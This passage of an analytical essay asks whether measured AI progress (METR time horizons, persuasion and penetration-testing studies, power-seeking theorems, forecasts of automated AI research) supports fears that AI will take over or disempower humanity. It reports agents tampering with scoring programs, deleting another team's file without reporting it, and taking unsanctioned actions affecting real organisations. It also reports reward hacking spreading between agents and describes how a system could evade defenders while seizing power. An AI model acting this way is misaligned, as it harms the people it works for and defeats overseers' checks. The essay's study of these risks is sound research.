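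| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve, ratio of 5 | METR's curve, ratio of 2.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 2.4 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 56 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 25 minutes |

At 99% reliability the estimates differ by a factor of seven, and nobody has the data to choose between them. In all three, very reliable work is limited to tasks far shorter than the headline horizon. This limit is less reassuring because it may be temporary. Closing a 69-fold gap with today's headline horizon would take about six doublings, and the 80% horizon has so far doubled as quickly as the 50% one.

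Real agents' failures are less random than a constant hazard implies, and this matters more than the exact ratio. If failures were purely random, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each task would pass all six attempts on only about one task in 64, and fail all six just as rarely. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures depend mostly on which task it faces, and much less on chance during the attempt.

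Trying again therefore helps less than the model implies. On a third of these tasks, six attempts were no better than one. Success should also fall more slowly than the model implies as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 45% of two-hour tasks, close to the 50% for an agent with a half-life of two hours on every task. On eight-hour tasks it succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 6% for the agent with the single half-life.

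### Small gains per step, and errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that gains that look negligible on short tests can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. If the chance of failure is the same at every step, as in the fifty-step example, a model with accuracy p per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

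| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would look like a plateau on most benchmarks, but it doubles the length of task a model can complete half the time. When accuracy is close to 100%, that length in steps is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles it.

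Measured task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, nearly three times as fast as we would expect if errors per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss in the scaling laws. At the rates of growth that Epoch AI estimated in early 2025, the reducible loss would halve about every 1.6 years, so task length would double in the same time. Either the errors that stop an agent fell much faster than the average loss, or a large part of the gain came from something other than lower loss. The second seems likely for recent models, because o3 has nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, but its horizon was still clearly above METR's long-run trend.

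The arithmetic assumes that a mistake leaves later steps as reliable as before. Sinha's team tested this by giving models the knowledge and the plan they needed, so that they only had to carry out the plan. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps in models that did not reason before acting. This is not very surprising, because a base model is trained to continue text the way it began, and a record full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. A model with this tendency does worse on long tasks than it would under a constant hazard, because its chance of failing at each step grows as the run goes on.

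But when Qwen3, an open-weight model, reasoned before each step, its accuracy at the hundredth turn stayed fairly stable. This is a good reason to doubt the old argument that language models can never act for long because their errors must accumulate. Errors did accumulate in one kind of model, but post-training and longer reasoning removed most of the effect in this experiment. Because the steps were simple and the plan was given, the experiment tested execution and provides little evidence about whether a model would notice a bad plan.

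### Messier work and other fields

Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. At equal length, agents did worse on the messier tasks, especially when feedback was unclear or they had to look for information nobody had pointed them to. However, their scores rose about as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones, with no sign of a plateau.

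METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. It also reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Ord notes that for some tasks, the time a person needs is a poor guide to how hard the task is for AI. Some spatial puzzles that people solve almost at once are hard for AI, and AI can quickly do some tasks that would take a person extremely long.

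Some evidence also suggests that the recent speed-up is partly confined to programming and mathematics, the main targets of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI checked whether several measures of ability began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived. It found acceleration in three, all concentrated in those two fields. A fourth, WeirdML V2, in which models have no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to verify.

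METR's update of 20 November 2026 tested models on this kind of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude in the rest of their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now rate as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". The two findings about evaluation design are consistent only if METR's bar is somewhat lower than a design its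 staff would want to use. Either way, models improved a lot in one year on a task that no program can score.

Companies have started to publish results on how agents perform in their own work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how agents handle work its researchers delegate to them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They do well at checking on training runs but fail at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs models.

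Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such figures refute the time-horizon chart as a guide to real work. He finds that the 80% horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google, for the same models. For September's strongest models, the benchmarks imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes.

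This is the most serious challenge to the trend so far, but the factor of 33 overstates the difference in what the agents can do. An OpenAI researcher knows the company's code, while METR's contractors knew nothing of the tasks in advance. If the internal lengths are estimates of what such a researcher would need, the factor of 5 to 18 between contractors and maintainers accounts for much of the gap. Measuring at 80% success may also widen the gap, because some delegated tasks may be impossible, as one of the replies Naam lists points out. If 15% are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. Under a constant hazard, this makes the 80% horizon 3.7 times shorter but the 50% horizon only 1.3 times shorter. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Together these effects could produce a gap of about 18 to 66, though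 nobody has shown how large they are at OpenAI.

Naam's second finding is that the internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. This is harder to dismiss than the first finding, because a fixed handicap would not have changed the rate of growth. Researchers may have started to delegate harder tasks as the agents improved, which would keep the measured horizon down. Five months at one company is also very little data. But if the slower growth continues, it will be better evidence about real work than any test suite.

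A smaller experiment suggests the same. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

### How much of the third link this supplies

The third link holds for software. In seven years, the length of the tasks that leading models can finish grew from a few seconds to more than a working day, and the agents that finish them choose actions because the results bring them closer to a goal. This meets much of what Carlsmith means by agentic planning. Accepting this doesn't require any view about scaling laws, because METR's chart plots ability directly against time.

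A scaling law includes the input as a variable, so a forecaster can ask what happens if companies stop buying chips. METR's trend is more direct, but its horizontal axis shows only the release date. The trend combines the effects of more computation, better base models, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and it will continue only as long as their combined progress does.

Outside software, the link is much weaker but still exists. Agents do worse when goals are vague and results come slowly. They are improving on such tasks too, but nobody has measured well how fast, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends there to remain hard to establish. METR trusts its measurements only for tasks of up to 16 hours. A six-month project takes about 1,000 working hours, which is six doublings longer. Seizing power would probably be a project of that length, and it would consist largely of the work agents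 are now worst at.

People would also try to stop an AI from disempowering humanity. Only five tasks in METR's original set had anything to do with an opponent, and those were about writing code that can withstand an adversary. A 50% horizon may even understate what an agent can achieve if it can retry unobserved, at least on tasks where its failures are partly luck. But if people would shut the agent down after its first failure, the 99% horizon is the better guide, and for today's best agents that is probably still a matter of minutes.

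## From completing tasks to winning power against resistance

The fourth link of the inference assumes that skill at the kind of task METR measures carries over to opponents who adapt. A bank, an army or a rival company changes what it does once its people notice that someone is after their money or position, whereas a bug in a program stays the same while an agent tries to fix it.

A system that set out to take power would have to understand who holds power and how they would react, which Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. It would need money, computing power or control of machines, and it would have to persuade or hire people to do whatever it couldn't do itself. It would also have to avoid attracting attention until it was too strong to stop. Governments, companies and security teams would be using their own AI to work against it.

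### Ability relative to an opponent

Chess federations rate players with much the same formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, but with the opponent's strength in place of the test's difficulty. Unlike a test's difficulty, which is fixed, an opponent's strength can increase.

Under that formula with a slope of 1, an attacker two units weaker than the defender wins 12% of the time. If the attacker improves by four units while the defender stays the same, the attacker wins 88% of the time, but if the defender also improves by three units, the attacker wins only 27%. A forecaster who measured only the attacker would see the same four-unit gain in both cases.

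So no score on a fixed test can establish that an AI is able to disempower humanity. If Dung is right that dangerous AI would spread quickly from one laboratory to many, such a system would probably face opponents whose AI is about as capable. How much that would help people depends on whether the defenders' AI does what the defenders want, and Dung's reasons for expecting misalignment apply to that AI too.

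The advantage that attackers have in hacking doesn't automatically extend to taking over a civilisation. An attacker needs only one way into a network, while the defenders have to close them all. If the defenders have an independent 99% chance of closing each of 100 weaknesses, there is a 63% chance that at least one stays open. A takeover, however, would probably require winning many contests, and losing one of them could expose the whole attempt. A system with a 90% chance of winning each of 20 independent contests has only a 12% chance of winning them all. The real contests wouldn't be independent, since early gains would help with later ones and early suspicion would hurt.

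### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the essay on scaling myths, build much of their later work on the difference between what a system can do and what it is in a position to do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people owe their power mostly to technology, since human biology has changed little since prehistory. This is a good objection to Dung's analogy with other mammals. People with brains like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without controlling the fate of most other species, so superior cognition was not enough by itself. (A defender of Dung can answer that an AI would start out with all the technology that people have accumulated since.)

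In their view, capability turns into power only when people put a system to use, which takes time. In an example of their three stages from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, making a legal research tool from it is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to adopt the tool is diffusion. Most advances in generative AI so far belong to the invention stage. In slides for a talk, Narayanan adds that models can often do a task without doing it reliably, and that passing the bar exam does not show that an AI can do a lawyer's job.

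Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policy to focus on how much power people give to AI. They recommend familiar methods from security engineering, such as granting a program only the permissions it needs, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that cut it off. They also think a system would have to prove itself in unimportant roles before anyone trusted it with important ones, so one that catastrophically misread its instructions would be caught early.

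One good reply is that the distinction holds, but an AI system might not need permission to gain power. A system that is good at hacking can obtain access that nobody granted, and a persuasive one can talk people into granting it. Competition may also lead companies to hand over control sooner than is wise. Success in unimportant roles is weak evidence of how a system would act in important ones if it can tell when the stakes are low. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to a different step, Narayanan and Kapoor's inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually. The essay's objection is that the effects may be gradual only at first.

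Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability does not become power by itself, and a forecast of disempowerment has to explain how capability would become power. But the safeguards they propose are recommendations. Whether these limit AI's power depends on how many developers and users adopt them and how well they work against a system that is trying to get around them.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be able to do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since compared AI with several kinds of skilled persuader in almost 19,000 conversations.

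In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. To give the human persuaders a fair chance, the researchers offered them prizes of up to £1,000. They also let elite debaters, including four world champions, choose the topics and paid them to prepare. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the neutral chat.

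| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. It made their messages longer and denser in facts, but the improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

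The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much opinion moved, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

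A further experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction look doubtful but doesn't refute it, because giving pennies to a children's charity barely goes against the giver's interests.

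These large differences in skill are much weaker evidence about power. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable at all. The effect on donations had also become undetectable. Reaching enough people would be another problem. Giving 30 million voters one 14-minute conversation each would take 7 million hours of their time, and outside a paid survey most of them would have no reason to agree. Nobody in these experiments argued the other side, whereas in an election both campaigns could use AI. An advantage over human debaters would then matter less than an advantage over the other campaign's model.

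Some of these obstacles would be smaller if the targets were a few officials or engineers who already talk to the system every day. Hackenburg and colleagues mention AI auditors as possible targets, but their participants were online volunteers with no special training and no responsibility for the outcome.

### Hacking

In December 2025, the security startup Gray Swan and Stanford University published *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin and colleagues, 2025). Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 computers. The best agent found nine real weaknesses and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. About 82% of its reports were valid. Gray Swan's *Latest News* summarises the paper as showing that purpose-built AI agents can outperform most human professionals.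 Off-the-shelf agents did worse than most of the people, so much of the result came from the software around the model.

The models in that study are now a year old, and today's would presumably do better. But the university had agreed to the test, so no security team was trying to remove the agent while it looked for weaknesses. After finding a weakness, an AI trying to gain power would also have to keep its access, move money or machines, and survive an investigation.

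The results on persuasion and hacking reveal a problem with Dung and Carlsmith's threshold, which is outperforming people at some tasks that bring power. AI now seems to meet it for persuasion in text conversations, yet no AI is close to ruling anybody. Being better than people at a few such tasks is evidently not enough, even for systems that can plan. The important ability is combining these skills over months against people who are responding, and no published test measures it. The evidence on AI acting outside human control is mixed and comes mostly from artificial tests. However, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a British government evaluation.

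### Disempowerment without a takeover

AI's ability to win power against resistance matters only if disempowerment requires a contest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if AI improves slowly and no system ever tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these systems need people to function. Household spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century around 60% of national income went to labour. Companies have to pay workers and please customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

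AI that can do most work more cheaply than people would remove companies' and states' dependence on human workers. Companies that kept strict human oversight would lose to companies that delegated decisions to faster AI systems. Workers would have less reason to train for jobs that might disappear, which would make AI even more attractive to employers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Each change would make the others harder to resist, since companies could spend their new wealth on influencing laws and public opinion.

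The process may not look like a disaster at first. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or government payments while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

This route needs a very different bridging assumption from a takeover. It assumes that an AI can be a good enough substitute for human labour and judgement across most of the economy. The AI doesn't have to outwit a government, hide, or understand power. It doesn't need 99% reliability either, because a business can check its work and try again. This route doesn't even need Dung's premise that some AI will try to disempower humanity.

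But the gradual route needs assumptions that a takeover does not. AI has to be broadly capable, whereas a takeover might succeed with a few exceptional skills. Institutions that no longer need people have to stop serving them, and people have to fail to prevent this while they still hold votes, property and armies. That failure is possible, but it is less plausible than a failure to stop one sudden attack, because people would have much more time to notice. Norway is some evidence against the assumption about institutions, since its democracy has survived a large income from oil, which needs few workers. The evidence is weak, though, because most Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

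The gradual route also depends more on timing, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly is a stronger objection to it than to a takeover, which one badly controlled system could begin. If hospitals, courts and ministries take decades to reorganise around AI, they will still need people during that time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that competition will speed up adoption, and that workers can lose their bargaining power before companies replace all of them. The speed of adoption is an empirical question, and neither loss curves nor time horizons measure it. Hong's finding that no current model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees suggests that AI has not yet fully replaced staff even at an organisation that studies it.

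People could also take power with the help of AI, a possibility between these two routes. Hackenburg and colleagues expect persuasive AI to benefit whoever can deploy the best systems, or the companies that supply them, though they add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists too. Most people could lose their influence this way while a few kept theirs. This would not disempower humanity as a whole, but those few might later lose control too.

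### What the power-seeking theorems prove

For a takeover to happen, an AI must both try to take power and be able to succeed. Instrumental convergence is the usual reason to expect that capable systems would try, and some researchers have attempted to prove a version of it. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021).

Turner and colleagues study Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on the state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. They define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could obtain from there, taken over many possible reward functions. A state has more power if it lets the agent do well whatever its goal turns out to be.

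A robot is at a fork. If it turns left, somebody switches it off. If it turns right, it can choose among three rooms. It is rewarded only for where it ends up, and each of the four possible endings has a different reward. The rewards can be assigned to the endings in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the highest reward is in one of the rooms, so the optimal robot turns right. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best available reward averages 0.5 on the left and 0.75 on the right, so the robot also has more power on the right.

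The theorems generalise this. Suppose relabelling some states would turn the options after one action into part of the options after a second action. Then, for any reward function, the second action, which leaves more options open, is optimal in at least half of the ways of rearranging the rewards among the states. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with very few options, so most reward functions, in this sense, favour avoiding it.

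The proof is sound, and it establishes something people had argued only informally. But "most" refers to a count of rearranged reward functions. Developers don't choose a reward function by shuffling, and they could reward the robot for switching itself off when it has finished. The theorems also concern optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extends the argument to many ways of choosing actions that are not optimal, but it still counts possible goals and doesn't establish which ones training produces.

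The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that this and similar theorems fall well short of what the argument for existential risk needs. Even if power would be useful for most goals, an agent may not pursue it, or may not pursue enough to disempower humanity. The robot that turns right seeks power in the technical sense, and so does a student who chooses a degree that keeps several careers open. For such power-seeking to lead to catastrophe, an agent must want much more power than it could get peacefully, and taking it from people must be its best option.

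J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method in *Instrumental Divergence*. He asks what a perfectly rational agent would choose if its basic desires were selected at random. He finds that such an agent tends towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no similar tendency towards acquiring resources or improving itself, which are both on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of convergent goals. Gallow concludes that the tendencies he does find give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

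The size of a bias matters as much as its direction. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 each lead to one outcome and the last leaves three outcomes open. With random rewards, the last action is optimal with probability 3/102, or about 2.9%, compared with about 1% for each of the others. It is three times as likely to be optimal as any other action, but the agent still chooses something else 97% of the time. In the fork, the same threefold advantage gave a probability of 75% only because there were just two actions.

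Gallow's and Thorstad's objections don't refute the informal case for instrumental convergence. If developers train a system to pursue a demanding goal over a long period, and people might interrupt it, the system has reasons to avoid interruption that don't depend on random rewards. But the theorems don't establish how likely training is to produce such a system. They also don't establish how competent it would be, because they assume that the agent finds the best policy.

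### Whether more capable models misbehave more

If capability brought bad tendencies, the strongest models should misbehave the most. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, allows a rough comparison. It measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks, including by tampering with the scoring program or crossing a boundary to reach a goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

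| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

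Cheating does not rise with capability here. Astra and Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models and cheat very little, while several weaker models cheat often. Newer models also cheat less than older ones from the same company, and Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Opus 5. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but they can't explain a gap between 1% and 60%. The obvious explanation is that developers differ in how hard and how well they train against cheating. This is good evidence against inferring a model's tendencies from its capability alone.

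It is much weaker evidence that the best models are safe. An agent that cheats on a task is usually trying to complete it, which is very different from wanting power. Cheating may still matter, since Faisal reports Anthropic's finding that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled way to measure whether AI would try to seize control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on those items but not on similar ones.

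How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the situation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. The cheating carried over to new problems. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A cheating rate like 0.8% for a single agent could therefore be a poor guide to how a large group of copies would behave, and a takeover would probably involve a large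 group.

Even a real decline in bad tendencies might not reduce the danger, because the risk depends on the chance that a system attempts something harmful multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. As an illustration only, suppose the two ends of Gray Swan's range were the rates at which two systems attempt a harmful fifty-step plan. A system that attempts the plan 62.8% of the time and gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed in about 0.3% of cases. A system that attempts it 0.8% of the time, almost 80 times less often, but gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed more often, in about 0.5% of cases.

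Current safety judgements rely heavily on the chance of success being low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low, up from "very low" in the previous edition, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report's first supporting claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later claims concern their alignment and the safeguards around them.

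METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also concluded, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the alignment training and the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed.

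If METR is right, the fourth link does not yet hold for Anthropic's models, because they aren't good enough at the things a catastrophe would require. That counts against the view that today's systems could already take over, but this reason weakens as models become more capable. It may not weaken gradually, since Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that the relevant capabilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale.

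## Ways to support the near-term premise without relying on loss

Someone who accepts all the gaps in the inference from loss to power can still hold that dangerous AI is near. The case can start from measured abilities, AI's growing part in AI research, the record of past forecasts, or how little anyone knows about what comes next, instead of from loss.

### Extrapolating abilities directly

The most detailed forecast from measured abilities is AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group is best known for AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its model estimates when AI will reach several milestones:

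- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. This requires two bridging assumptions: what time horizon an AI needs before a company can do without its programmers, and how fast the horizon grows. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and doubles at a constant rate. If the Automated Coder requires a horizon of three working years (about 6,000 hours) and the doubling time is 5.5 months, it is 69 months away. If it requires one working year and the doubling time is four months,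 it is 44 months away.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, made these two changes in early 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of them. The full model lets the doubling time vary, so its dates differ from the simple sum. He shortened the doubling time because of new measurements, but lowering the requirement from three years to one was a judgement about the bridge, made because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

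By August the group thought this method had huge weaknesses. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would. They prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

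months to Automated Coder = T × log₂((U_needed − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time (T) of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. These medians imply log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
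| Uplift now is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff and the 1.2 from the top of the range in a METR study, which METR thought was biased downwards. Staff surveys are poor evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of one in an earlier risk report, it objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers about their own speed-up. Lifland and his co-authors reasonably reply that a bias has little effect on the estimated doubling time unless the bias is growing. If staff always overstate uplift minus one by a factor of two, the forecast is only one doubling, or five months, too early.

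The remaining disagreement is very large. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, and he was 90% sure of it by April 2030. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, and he was 90% sure of it by October 2070. They work on the same model, and both forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes fewer assumptions than the AI Futures model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. If computation and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. The model reaches that date without full automation of coding or superhuman research taste (the ability to choose good experiments), so a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on the most aggressive parts of the larger model.

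These forecasts don't rely on loss, so they avoid the first two links of the inference, but not the fourth. An Automated Coder writes software, and a Superhuman AI Researcher improves AI. Only the third milestone covers strategy and persuasion, and the forecast reaches it by assuming that automated research can produce skill at nearly everything, including work that no program can score. Even a system better than every human expert might face opponents with equally good AI.

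### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest recent evidence for an early date is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and is confident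 that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain it.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence is fairly sensitive to method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, because the acceleration becomes clear only with unreleased models.

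The start of the acceleration may also have another explanation. If Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suggested, its models' scores would have risen faster in late 2025 even without much help from AI. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed at that stage, and credits AI mainly for the present pace.

If METR is right, the effect on researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

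1. Progress comes from more computation and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to speed up by more than the total, by perhaps two to three times.
2. Researchers need computation to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up algorithms by some factor requires speeding up labour by the square of it, which is four to nine times.
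3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough figure is ten times.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. She notes that her figure is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally, but given METR's view of such surveys, that agreement shouldn't count for much. The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. With Epoch AI's early-2025 growth rates for computation and algorithms, the first two steps turn a doubling of progress into an elevenfold speed-up of labour, but they turn a 1.4-fold increase in progress into a speed-up of less than fourfold.

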